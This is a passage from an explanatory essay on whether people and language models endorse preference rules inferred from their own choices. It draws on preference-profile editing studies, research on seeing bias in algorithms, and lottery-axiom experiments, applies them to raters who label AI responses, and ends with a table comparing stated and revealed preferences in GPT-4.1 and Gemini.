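Next, the model compared each pair of options on each dimension, once in each order, and the researchers kept only the consistent judgments. A Bradley–Terry fit turned these judgments into a score for each option. Finally, a regression linked the scores to the options' embeddings, which gave each named dimension a direction in the same space as the options.

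The list was made before any participant had made a choice, so it limits what the program can later propose. For example, someone who picks films by their lead actor will find no statement about actors to accept.

Still, using readable dimensions doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. One group in each study made choices without seeing any statements. For these people, a model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. It also did at least as well as a model that used the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most.

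### Three statements after every choice

Participants practised on five examples, in which they said which of two options had more of some quality and learned whether their answer matched the program's. This made them less likely to misread a term such as "tradition adherence" later, and it also taught them to use the program's definitions.

They then made 20 choices. For dilemmas, they picked the action they found "more ethical or understandable", and for films, the one they would rather watch right now. After each choice, two of the three groups in each study saw three statements about themselves, covering the dimensions on which the two options differed most.

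The wording depended on how large the difference was. The researchers divided the possible differences on each dimension into five equal-sized groups, each with its own phrase. For films, the phrases were, in order, "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". Someone who picked a much funnier film would read that they "love" humour intensity.

That is a lot to conclude from one choice. The same person might pick a much more serious film a minute later and be told that they prefer to skip humour. Someone who deletes either statement could mean that it isn't true of them or that it isn't why they picked that film. An inferred rule, by contrast, summarises many labels. The participants saw such summaries only at the end, when they were asked to compare two rather than accept or reject one.

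One group could affirm or remove each statement. The other could move it to any of the five levels, with the program's guess already selected. The second method lets people say more, but if a participant leaves every guess unchanged, the data don't show whether they agreed or weren't reading.

### How the answers enter the fit

The researchers combined the choices and the answers by finding the ten weights θ that minimise

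−Σ log σ(±uₜ · θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the Bradley–Terry penalty for giving low probability to a choice the person made. For choice t, uₜ lists how far the first option exceeds the second on each dimension, and the sign is plus if the person picked the first and minus if they picked the second. The second term keeps the weights small, since 20 choices are too few to justify extreme values on ten dimensions. The last term is a prior that pulls the weights towards θ̄, the weights suggested by the person's answers to the statements. μ controls how strongly it pulls, and setting μ to zero ignores the answers.

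If a person's choices carried no information about humour, only the last two terms would affect the humour weight, and its best value would be μ/(λ + μ) times the prior's. With the settings used for dilemmas during the experiment (μ = 2, λ = 0.01), that is 99.5% of the prior's value, so the answers almost entirely determine a weight when the choices carry little information about it.

To build the prior, the program averages the values of the answers on each dimension and counts a removed statement as zero. Say humour came up five times, with a proposed value of +1 after three choices and −1 after two:

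- If the person affirms all five statements, the average is 0.2.
- If they remove the two negative ones, it is 0.6.
- If they can change levels and move the two negative ones to +1, it is 1.0.

Removing an inferred preference is a weaker correction than reversing it. A person who dislikes comedies might choose one because the alternative is a war film. If they can only affirm or remove the resulting inference that they like comedies, they can delete it but can't record that they dislike them.

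The program then rescales the whole prior to match the overall size of the weights fitted from choices alone, so only the pattern of removals across dimensions matters. If removals halved the average on every dimension, the rescaling would restore it, and the prior would be the same as if the person had affirmed everything. A participant who thinks all the statements are overconfident therefore can't weaken the prior by deleting them evenly.

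### Prediction and preference come apart on films

At the end, participants compared two profiles of themselves, drawn as bar charts of the qualities they valued most and least. One used their answers and the other used only their choices. They marked on a six-point scale which one felt more accurate, without knowing which was which.

| Choices and response mode | Accuracy change, tuned settings | Accuracy change, settings used live | Preference for the edited profile |
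|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.37 |

A positive number in the last column means that people leaned towards the edited profile, and all four preferences were statistically significant. The "tuned" column comes from an analysis after the experiment, in which the researchers chose settings such as μ using some participants' data and tested them on others' data.

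Wojtowicz and colleagues highlight the third row, where people clearly preferred profiles that predicted no better. The variation in individual results suggests that a true gain of more than about one point is unlikely.

However, the profiles people compared all came from the live settings, which relied more heavily on the answers than the tuned settings did. With the live settings, neither film group had a reliable gain in accuracy, even though one of them had the strongest preference of any group (+1.37). The gap between preference and prediction is therefore broader than the −0.7 suggests, although "feels more accurate" still tests recognition rather than approval.

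In the final test, participants also rated the accuracy of a prediction from each model, usually for a new pair on which the two models disagreed. All four groups rated the edited model's prediction higher. In the affirm-or-remove group for films, the difference was 0.70 points on the six-point scale. But the edited model was no better at predicting the 20 choices participants had already made.

Several explanations could reconcile these results. The two rated pairs were unusual because the program favoured disagreements in which one model was confident, so a small overall difference could look large in them. People may also readily accept a prediction that someone has highlighted for them. Or the edited profile may describe lasting tastes, while "which would you rather watch right now?" partly measures mood. A profile can correctly say that someone loves historical dramas even if they are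 too tired to watch one this evening.

People might also prefer the edited profile because they want to be consistent, since they had just approved many of the statements behind it. Asking them to compare the same two profiles a month later would help check this.

### What the gain on dilemmas includes

The 4.5-point gain on dilemmas suggests that people can correct a model of themselves, but it could also have come from using a prior, which the comparison model lacked. A participant who affirmed every statement would still have created a prior, because the proposed levels restate the choices in a simpler form. Averaging choices in this way can give steadier weights than fitting ten weights to 20 choices, so part of the gain could have appeared even if nobody had removed anything. A third model, with every statement affirmed automatically, would show how much the edits contributed.

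The film results suggest this can't be a general explanation, since affirming and removing added nothing there. They also suggest the response mode matters, because the 3.3-point gap between the two modes on films is probably too large to be chance. The 2.2-point gap in the other direction on dilemmas could easily be chance. Being able to reverse a statement may matter more for films, where people often know they dislike something.

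The answers helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without the answers converged. At least for prediction, developers therefore have more reason to ask a rater about inferred rules after a dozen labels than after thousands.

### How often people said no

Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report how often participants removed a statement or changed its level. They have released the participants' data, so other researchers could calculate it.

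A raw removal rate would need some care to interpret. The researchers ran simulated participants who each cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions. They removed any statement that concerned a dimension they didn't care about or pointed the wrong way, and made mistakes 10% of the time. Because the program picks its three statements by how much the options differ, about three quarters of the statements would concern dimensions the participant didn't care about. That implies a removal rate of at least 70%, even though every simulated participant has clear tastes and usually reports them correctly.

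If real participants had removed 70% of the statements, that wouldn't show that people disown their preferences, because the program might have inferred too much from each choice. A low removal rate would also be ambiguous, because the experiment included no deliberately false statements, and choice blindness experiments suggest that people often accept false descriptions.

Knowing which statements people removed would be more useful. If they mostly removed statements about qualities they had sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, they were probably correcting bad guesses. If they removed "you aren't into" statements but kept equally well-supported "you like" statements, they may have been choosing the more attractive description of themselves.

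### Accepting "value" and refusing "downplay"

For dilemmas, the five verbs were "downplay", "underweight", "are neutral about", "value" and "prioritize". One of the ten dimensions was moral integrity, whose low end covers actions that may compromise personal ethics for convenience or gain. So after some choices, the program could show people a statement that they downplay moral integrity.

Few people would agree to that, whatever they had chosen. "Underweight" is also an odd word to ask anyone to accept, because it means giving something less weight than it deserves. Someone who thinks they give integrity the right weight has to reject the statement, even if that weight is small. The film verbs are much more neutral, since not being into action films is nothing to be ashamed of.

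Selective removals would bias the weights. Suppose three of a person's choices favoured integrity, scored +0.5 each, and three went against it, scored −0.5 each. If the person affirms all six inferred statements, the average is zero. If they remove the three unflattering ones, the average rises to +0.5, and the prior now describes someone who values integrity, although their choices were evenly split.

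People who edit their profiles to look good might still improve the predictions. If most people usually pick the action with more integrity, a flattering prior moves everyone towards the typical answer, which can help a model with only 20 choices per person. A rise in accuracy would then be compatible with this kind of editing. We can't tell from the study whether this happened, because all the participants saw the same verbs. A good test would be to use the wording "gives less weight to moral integrity than most people do", which describes the same pattern without saying that the weight is wrong.

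Film preferences were also about 2.2 times as strong as dilemma preferences in the profile comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues think film tastes are easier to put into words. Another possibility is that people compare two descriptions of their film tastes more freely because neither is embarrassing.

### The same ratings, attributed to an algorithm

A developer can also word the statement so that it describes a model instead of the rater. "You prefer longer answers" and "a model trained on your labels prefers longer answers" might describe the same data, but only the first is a claim about the rater's character.

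Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested the effect of this kind of change in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* reports more than 6,000 participants across nine experiments. In the first, people rated how likely they were to rent each of several fictional Airbnb listings. Each listing showed an average star rating and a host's name that the researchers had chosen because Americans associate it with Black or white people.

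Participants then read about research on how a host's race can bias such ratings, and looked at a set of ratings. Depending on the group, these were:

- their own ratings, described as their own
- their own ratings, described as an algorithm's
- their own ratings, described as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices.

Participants judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced the ratings. They saw more bias when they thought an algorithm or another person had made the ratings. This happened even when the ratings were their own, so their belief about the source was enough to change their judgment.

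The same pattern appeared in other experiments, which used ride-hailing drivers whose photographs revealed their age, gender and attractiveness. Morewedge (2024) reports in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the pattern also held among participants who belonged to the group facing the bias, such as women judging gender bias.

For inferred rules, this suggests that raters would more readily agree that a model trained on their labels favours length than that they do themselves. With a real model, raters could sincerely and correctly say that the model favours length and they don't, because a model can learn a cue that never influenced the rater. That can't explain the answers about the disguised ratings, because those participants were judging whether race had influenced numbers they had entered themselves a few minutes earlier.

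### Self-protection or missing evidence

One explanation is that people know about the influence and don't want to admit it. Another, which Morewedge argues for, is that when people examine their own decisions, they search their memory for conscious thoughts about race, find none and conclude that race played no part. They can't search their memory this way for an algorithm's decisions, so they look at the results, where a pattern is easier to see.

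The experiments support both explanations to some extent. The difference remained when participants were paid a bonus for matching the judgment of someone else who saw the same ratings. The bonus gave people who privately saw their own bias but were reluctant to admit it a reason to report it, though it may not have been enough to outweigh a small embarrassment. People who scored high on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more than in oneself, also showed the largest difference, as Morewedge's explanation predicts.

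But missing evidence can't fully explain the difference, because the difference depended on the cue. People were as willing to say that star ratings had influenced them as to say that the ratings had influenced the algorithm. They probably had no better access to how stars affected their intuitions than to how race did, but a preference for well-reviewed flats is easier to admit. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Morewedge says that seeing their decisions added up helps people recognise a bias, but that self-protective motives still interfere.

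People are probably more willing to admit being swayed by length than by race, but less willing than by star ratings. Liking longer answers isn't shameful in ordinary life, but a paid rater has more reason to deny it. If so, attributing the rule to a model should change answers about length more among professional raters than among people choosing for themselves. It should hardly change answers about accuracy. None of these experiments tested a cue of this kind.

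The wording of the question also matters. Participants judged whether "bias" had influenced the ratings, so answering yes meant both recognising an influence and condemning it. A rater who thinks length is a fair sign of effort might deny being biased towards long answers and still agree that they prefer them.

### Correcting what one can see

In the final experiment, participants could change the ratings they had just evaluated. All of them saw their own ratings, which the researchers attributed either to them or to an algorithm. Participants were more likely to correct ratings they thought came from an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased.

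Someone who changes a rating because race influenced it does more than agree that a pattern exists. They apply a standard to a particular case, which is closer to approval than anything in the film study. The corrected ratings also give a developer data to train on. A developer could tell a rater that a model had produced a set of labels, and the rater could then correct what were originally their own labels.

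That procedure relies on deception, and its success may depend on which bias is being corrected. Almost everyone agrees that a host's race shouldn't affect a rental, so the researchers could treat a smaller racial gap as an improvement. People don't agree to the same extent about how much length should count. If raters who think they're correcting a machine replace half of the long answers they chose with short ones, the developer can't assume the new labels are better, because the raters might be overcorrecting for a fault they expect machines to have.

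Some evidence suggests that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found that people thought sexism was a stronger motive for a discriminatory act when an algorithm committed it than when a person did. But Celiktutan and colleagues found that participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm's. The difference they found was between how participants judged their own decisions and how they judged everyone else's, human or not. The two results may differ because participants judged a single sexist act in one case and a table of rental ratings in the other, which provide very different evidence.

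Comparing an inferred rule with human judgment can also make annotators more likely to accept it. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes research in which AI decisions seemed less problematic to people who had human shortcomings in mind. A developer who introduces a rule by describing how unreliable human raters are could therefore get a different answer from one who warns that models learn bad habits.

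A practical compromise would be to show raters what a model trained on their labels does, and then which of their own labels fit the same pattern, without disguising either. A rater who condemns the pattern in the model but excuses it in the labels would at least have to think about why.

### Reflecting while labelling

Developers could also ask raters for their reasons while they work, before any program infers a rule. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 crowd workers who judged the fairness of short texts. The workers first described their social identities and how these affected them. For each judgment, they marked which parts of their background seemed relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them and wrote a short explanation. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews about the experience.

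Reflection slowed the workers down and led some to consider other people's perspectives or change their views. Many expressed uncertainty about their own judgments. Arzberger and colleagues also report a burden on the workers, since explaining a judgment through their own lives can mean disclosing painful experiences to a stranger.

These workers never saw a rule inferred from their labels, so none of them accepted or rejected one. The study still bears on what a rejection might mean. If thinking about a judgment can change it, a rater may reject a rule because they have changed their mind since labeling, even though the labels accurately recorded their view at the time.

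Arzberger and colleagues object in principle to inferring people's characteristics from their labels, because it treats workers as things to predict and ignores their own interpretation. The program that Wojtowicz and colleagues built answers part of this objection, because participants could overrule its guesses, but they couldn't add a reason that was missing from the list. In the fairness study, workers supplied the reasons themselves, but the task took much longer, averaging 32 minutes for two rounds of judging. At £9 an hour, that costs about £4.80 per person, which a developer might pay for a sample of labels but would be unlikely to pay for all of them.

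Raters may most need to review the rules inferred from their quick judgments. *Automating Automaticity* starts from the finding that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones and can lead to behaviour that people don't consciously want. Its lab experiment suggests that algorithms trained on more automatic choices are more biased. If the same holds for preferences about length and formatting, raters will probably reject more of the rules inferred from their fastest labels. A developer who records how long each label took could test this by inferring one set of rules from the fast half and another from the slow half, then showing the rater both.

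### The missing study of AI responses

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to AI responses, but only to find dimensions. No one made choices or reacted to statements. From 50 responses, the program produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity, depth and practicality.

These dimensions would be harder to use with raters than the ones for films. They captured 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. They also overlapped more, averaging 0.54 on a measure where 1 means that a dimension is unrelated to the others, compared with more than 0.8 in the other domains. A rater could therefore receive several statements that mean the same thing.

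The names of the dimensions could also affect whether a rater accepts an inferred preference. The program describes the low end of conciseness as "wordy", with excessive elaboration and tangents, and the high end of depth as rich in detail and nuance. The invented rater, who picked the longer answer 80 times out of 100, might be told after one choice that they love depth and after another that they aren't into conciseness. They would probably accept the first and delete the second, and the developer would learn very little about how they view length.

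Sustainability is also on the list. Community Alignment's raters probably marked down irrelevant advice about it. Raters who did so could then read that they don't care about sustainability, and they would have good reason to object.

None of these studies reports how often raters accept rules inferred from their own labels of AI responses. A study of this could use the labels developers already have, existing software to extract the rules, and the interface from the film experiment. The main addition would be to vary how the rules are presented. Some raters would read that they tend to choose longer answers, and others would read that a model trained on their labels tends to choose them. Raters in both groups would say whether the description is right and, separately, whether answers should be judged that way.

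The study wouldn't have to be large, because with 200 raters per version, a difference between 50% and 65% acceptance would be about three times its standard error. If blaming the model made raters more willing to recognise a preference for length but didn't change their views on whether length should count, the developer could treat the original denials as self-protection and the disapproval as sincere. If the disapproval changed too, raters' views on whether length should count would also depend on whom they thought they were judging.

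## Economics experiments on conflicts between choices and principles

A rater who says length should not count, but keeps picking the longer answer, could resolve the conflict by changing the labels or by giving up the principle. Economists have studied a similar conflict since the 1960s, using lotteries. The principles in these studies are axioms, basic requirements that many economists think any rational set of choices should meet. Transitivity, for example, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

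People often break these axioms, but it is less clear whether they regard the violations as mistakes. If they do, economists can keep the axioms as a standard and help people meet it. Otherwise, correcting people's choices means imposing a standard they reject. A developer who wants to correct a rater's labels has the same problem.

### Two choices that don't fit together

Suppose a person will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. They first choose between A and B, then between C and D.

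| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people pick A over B and D over C, a pattern the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. It breaks the independence axiom, under which mixing the same third lottery into both options should not change which one a person prefers. Tickets 12–100 pay the same for A as for B, and the same for C as for D, so only tickets 1–11 should matter. On those tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so under the axiom anyone who picks A over B should also pick C over D.

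Expected utility theory, which Ellis and Huang also used to design some of their lottery questions, gives the same answer. Write u(x) for how much the person values winning x million dollars. Picking A over B requires, after subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides,

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

Picking D over C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1)

No values of u satisfy both.

Someone could still defend picking A and D. If they chose B and drew ticket 1, they would have given up a certain million, which would be hard to forget. If they chose D and drew ticket 1, they would probably have won nothing anyway. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, was not persuaded by such reasons. He wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error by reversing one of his own preferences.

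The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that the chooser should decide whether a choice that breaks an axiom is a mistake. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under his proposal, people who change a choice after learning which axiom it breaks regard their original choice as irrational. If they understand the axiom and stand by the choice, it is rational for them. The same pair of choices can therefore be a mistake for Savage and reasonable for someone else.

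### Arguments for and against the axiom

In an early test in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices of this kind and gave them arguments about the axiom. Few changed their choices. Herweg and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 and 2025 to modern experimental standards. After seeing arguments against their choices, many people kept ones that broke the axiom.

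*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews this research and describes Slovic and Tversky's second experiment, in which people read and rated arguments for and against independence before choosing. They found the argument against it more convincing, yet in the Allais problem most of them chose as expected utility theory requires. A 1979 study of 20 rules found a similar mismatch between how people ranked the rules and how they chose. A rater who rejects a rule inferred from their choices may therefore go on following it.

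### Putting money on a principle

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people commit to principles before making any choices. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw rules drawn with coloured circles, each circle standing for an unknown lottery. For each rule, they decided whether to let the experimenters apply it on their behalf or to make the choice themselves.
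2. They made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck took from studies in which people had broken the axioms.
3. If they had selected a rule and then broken it, they saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

A random draw decided which decision counted for payment, so people who selected a rule carelessly could end up with a lottery they liked less. Selecting a rule in the first stage therefore comes close to endorsing it before knowing the options. People could then revise either the rule or their choices, which resembles reflective equilibrium on a small scale.

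On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom. But those who selected an axiom still broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who preferred to choose for themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If raters are similar, someone can sincerely endorse "length should not count" and still reward length as much as anyone else.

The table shows what people did when they saw a conflict.

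| Axiom | What it requires | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Make the same choice each time | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If A is the pick from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, pick A over C | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a change in the part that two lotteries share | 41% | 0% | 55% |
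| Independence | Ignore a third lottery mixed equally into both | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six axioms | | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| All control axioms | The opposite of each axiom | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people either changed their choices and dropped the rule, or made changes that still broke it.

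The control axioms test whether people simply agree with any rule an experimenter shows them. Each one reverses an axiom's conclusion, so the control for transitivity is "if A beats B and B beats C, pick C over A". Only about 11% of participants selected each control. When participants' choices conflicted with a control they had selected, they dropped the rule far more often than they did with the real axioms. But in a fifth of these conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the control, even though it was designed to be absurd.

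Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people recognised and corrected. They assume that a revised choice is closer to what the person wants, because the person now knows what the rule implies. That seems reasonable when someone sees their error as soon as they see the rule. It is less clear for a participant in a later online version, who wrote that the choices they switched were the ones that had troubled them most. This participant may have used the rule to settle close calls, in which case their original choices need not have been errors.

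People's reasons for leaving a conflict unresolved are also unclear. In a version where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they saw one for a given axiom and 65% the last time, by which point many of them were probably tired.

### The result for each axiom

The overall figure combines very different results for different axioms, and the result for the independence axiom, the one in the Allais example, is among the weakest. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this axiom again online with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with it, they changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases, the same rate as for the control version.

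The online study also tested whether participants could resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who scored below average on this test changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with the independence axiom and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices and dropped the axiom about equally often. If people changed their choices because they understood the axiom, we would expect high scorers to favor the axiom more than low scorers did, so deference to the rule is at least as good an explanation.

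Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time and corrected for some people contributing many more conflicts than others. People changed their choices to fit the axiom clearly more often than to fit its control for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that the data provide no evidence that people regard violations of the other four as mistakes.

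That conclusion is too strong for consistency. People changed their choices in 79% of those conflicts, but only seven conflicts involved the control version, too few for a useful comparison. The online data on independence include far more conflicts, 471 for the axiom and 216 for its control, so the lack of a difference there is more informative.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on independence of irrelevant alternatives. The main result held, but the effect was smaller. People who broke the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the control.

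The selection rates are more worrying for anyone who plans to show rules to raters online. In this experiment, 78% of participants selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, which served as a control. At these rates, if raters saw equal numbers of sensible and absurd rules, an accepted rule would have only a 60% chance of being sensible (0.78/1.29). In the original laboratory study, only 12% selected the control. The online participants may have been less attentive, but raters working quickly through a queue of tasks may be inattentive too.

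Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms because they notice them, but miss violations of complicated ones. Someone who leaves an Allais-type conflict unresolved may not have understood it, in which case they haven't rejected the axiom. Gilboa's test can't classify such a person until they understand the axiom.

### People who never wanted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their choices only if they had selected an axiom and then broken it. The 47% and 13% figures therefore exclude people who never wanted the axiom, broke it and would have kept their choice. Humphrey and Kruse objected to this exclusion, and Herweg and colleagues designed an experiment without it.

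The researchers tested four axioms on 237 people at the University of Bonn. They left out the control axioms, which might have made the real ones look good by comparison. They also called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". In the last stage, people saw all their choices related to an axiom at once, including those that followed it, whether or not they had selected that axiom.

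Average selection was 61%, ranging from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues then sorted the violations by how they ended:

- A violation was a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and changing their choices to follow it.
- It was intentional if the person ended up without the axiom and still breaking it.

By this count, 70% of the clear cases were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Only stochastic dominance had about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

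The result depends heavily on whom the researchers count. Their percentages work out to 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes, but in about 118 of the 167, the person had not selected the axiom. Among people who had selected it, mistakes outnumber intentional violations by 71 to 49. This is much closer to Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, where people who reconciled their choices with the axiom changed their choices 79% of the time and dropped the axiom the rest of the time. The remaining gap could come from the different axioms and lotteries, or from the changes in presentation.

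Both ways of counting are defensible because they answer different questions. Counting only the people who hold the principles shows how often people slip from their own principles. But we also need to know how many people never accepted the standard before deciding whether to correct everyone's choices. A developer who shows conflicts only to raters who endorse "length should not count" will learn nothing about the raters who think length is a fair sign of effort.

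People may agree with an axiom without selecting it, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to have it applied automatically. Others may want to follow the rule most of the time but be free to make exceptions.

### Showing people the same choice twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, presenting the same choice in several ways. For example, a participant might choose between two investments drawn as a tree of successive chance events, and later between the same investments with the final probabilities already worked out. If the two answers differed, the researchers showed the participant both, without stating any axiom, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. The participant could then change one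 choice, both or neither.

The researchers also showed people pairs of choices that already agreed, as a placebo. The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised inconsistent pairs towards consistency 46.0% of the time and changed consistent pairs only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to think again was not enough to make them change their answers. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and intransitive choices from 38.1% to 5.3%.

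Students did not become more consistent with one of the principles. Some chose differently after deciding to take a risk than they did when they faced the same situation without having made that decision. The rate of these inconsistencies was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps the safe option they had turned down still affected how they saw the later outcomes.

Participants also gave reasons for revising or keeping their choices. When they revised an inconsistent pair, they said they had made a mistake in 45.7% of answers, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38.4%. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the principle. The two reasons have different implications for labels, because a rater who has since changed their mind gave a label that was accurate at the time and is only now out of date. When participants kept different choices, they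 most often said that the situations were different (56.8%). About a quarter of the time they said the options were equally good, so their original choices may have been close to random.

The revisions only partly lasted. Students began the second session with fewer inconsistencies than at the start of the first, but more than at the end of it. Their reconsidered choices matched across the two sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their first answers. This suggests that reconsidering moved people slightly closer to stable choices.

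### Why the experiments disagree

Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people find an axiom too attractive when it is presented without context. Transitivity looks obviously right when drawn with coloured circles, and people see no reason to want an exception. In the experiments with arguments, by contrast, people read the case for breaking the rule, such as the regret of losing a million they could have had for certain. The control axioms don't correct for this, because seeing an absurd rule gives people no reason to doubt a sensible one.

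This can't be the whole explanation, because people revised 46% of inconsistencies in Benjamin and colleagues' study, which never stated its axioms. But the study did split the independence axiom into smaller steps that are easier to accept one at a time. Someone might accept every step and still resist the conclusion about A and D that follows from them. The choices were also hypothetical, so people lost no money by changing them.

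Making regret visible doesn't seem to explain the results from Bonn either. Herweg and colleagues had displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won with the other option. They then tested another 112 people with the plainer display from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Nobody broke stochastic dominance, but for the other three axioms, the share of clear violations that were intentional was again high, between 71% and 87%.

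People's responses may also depend on whether they see their choices together or one at a time. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented each conflict separately, so that people could make an exception in one case without giving up the rule. Herweg and colleagues showed related choices together, which lets people see that they keep making the same exception and perhaps conclude that they don't believe in the rule. No experiment has varied only how the choices are shown.

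### Confronting raters with their own labels

Developers already impose some of these axioms on raters. A reward model imposes transitivity because it gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a rater who tends to pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Splitting longer rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, imposes independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it assumes that a response ranked above another in the full list would also win if the rater saw only those two. These are the two axioms with the best evidence that people want to follow them, so raters might well accept both, although that evidence comes from choices between lotteries.

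The results are harder to apply to an inferred rule such as "prefers longer answers". In the experiments, people's choices broke axioms that the experimenters supplied. A program extracts an inferred rule from the labels, so the labels mostly follow it, and any conflict is with some other principle the rater holds, such as "length should not count". The developer has to ask the rater for that principle before pointing out a conflict. Such a principle also directly affects which answer should win, whereas most of the axioms only restrict how choices fit together. The exception is stochastic dominance, which determines which of two lotteries is better, and people changed their choices to fit it in only 29% of conflicts. The 47% therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels a rater would take back.

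Gilboa's criterion is also better suited to choosing between lotteries than to choosing between answers. How much risk to take with one's own money is largely a matter of taste, so the chooser's considered view can settle it. If the invented rater saw a fact-check and still insisted that a false answer was more accurate, the label would be wrong. Other people will also use a system trained on that label.

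Annotation studies could use the same procedure. The invented rater would first commit to a principle, then see the 26 pairs in which they picked the longer, less accurate answer, mixed with pairs that raise no conflict. For each pair, they could change the label, keep it as an exception or say that the principle was wrong. Seeing the pairs together would make the pattern clear. Because the rater would still judge each pair separately, they could explain, for example, that one long answer was also more complete.

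A developer who points out a conflict to raters would need to word it carefully. Benjamin and colleagues told people that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other elsewhere. They regret this wording because "but" hints at an error, and they recommend "and" instead. A paid rater has more reason than a student to act on such a hint, since the developer may also decide whether to offer the rater more work.

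Some raters will change labels just because they were shown a rule. To measure this, the developer could show other raters which of their labels conflict with an opposite principle, such as "the longer answer should win", and count how many they change. Unlike the control axioms, that principle isn't absurd, so some of those changes could be sincere too. But if raters revised 31% of their labels whichever principle they saw, as the online participants did with the independence axiom and its opposite, the developer would have no good reason to treat the revised labels as better than the originals.

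## Language models as raters

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that its model Claude ranks possible responses, and that these rankings can help train future versions of Claude. Software can infer a rule from a model's rankings just as it can from a person's, and the developer can then ask the model whether it endorses the rule.

Nobody seems to have run exactly this test on models that rate responses. But researchers have compared models' general principles with their choices, asked models what decided a choice, and trained models on hidden preferences to see whether the models could describe those preferences. The models' descriptions were partly accurate. It is much less clear what a model's approval of the rules inferred from its choices would add.

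### General principles and concrete choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions that make a model choose between two principles. One asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten wordings and took the share of answers favouring a principle as the model's stated preference. They then gave the model concrete scenarios in which each option stood for one of the principles, and varied one detail at a time, such as how many people would die. They took the share of choices matching a principle as the model's revealed preference.

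Let p be the share of general answers that favour a principle and q the share of concrete choices that follow it. One measure of the gap is the difference between them, |q − p|. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero when p and q are equal, and a departure of the same size gives a larger value when the principle was firmly stated. A fall from 90% to 50% gives 0.51, while a fall from 70% to 30% gives 0.34.

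| Kind of preference | Gap for GPT-4.1, in points | Gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 24.1 | 42.3 |
| Risk | 46.6 | 26.0 |
| Equality and fairness | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| Reciprocity | 61.7 | 28.8 |
| Miscellaneous | 32.1 | 63.2 |
| All | 37.1 | 35.5 |

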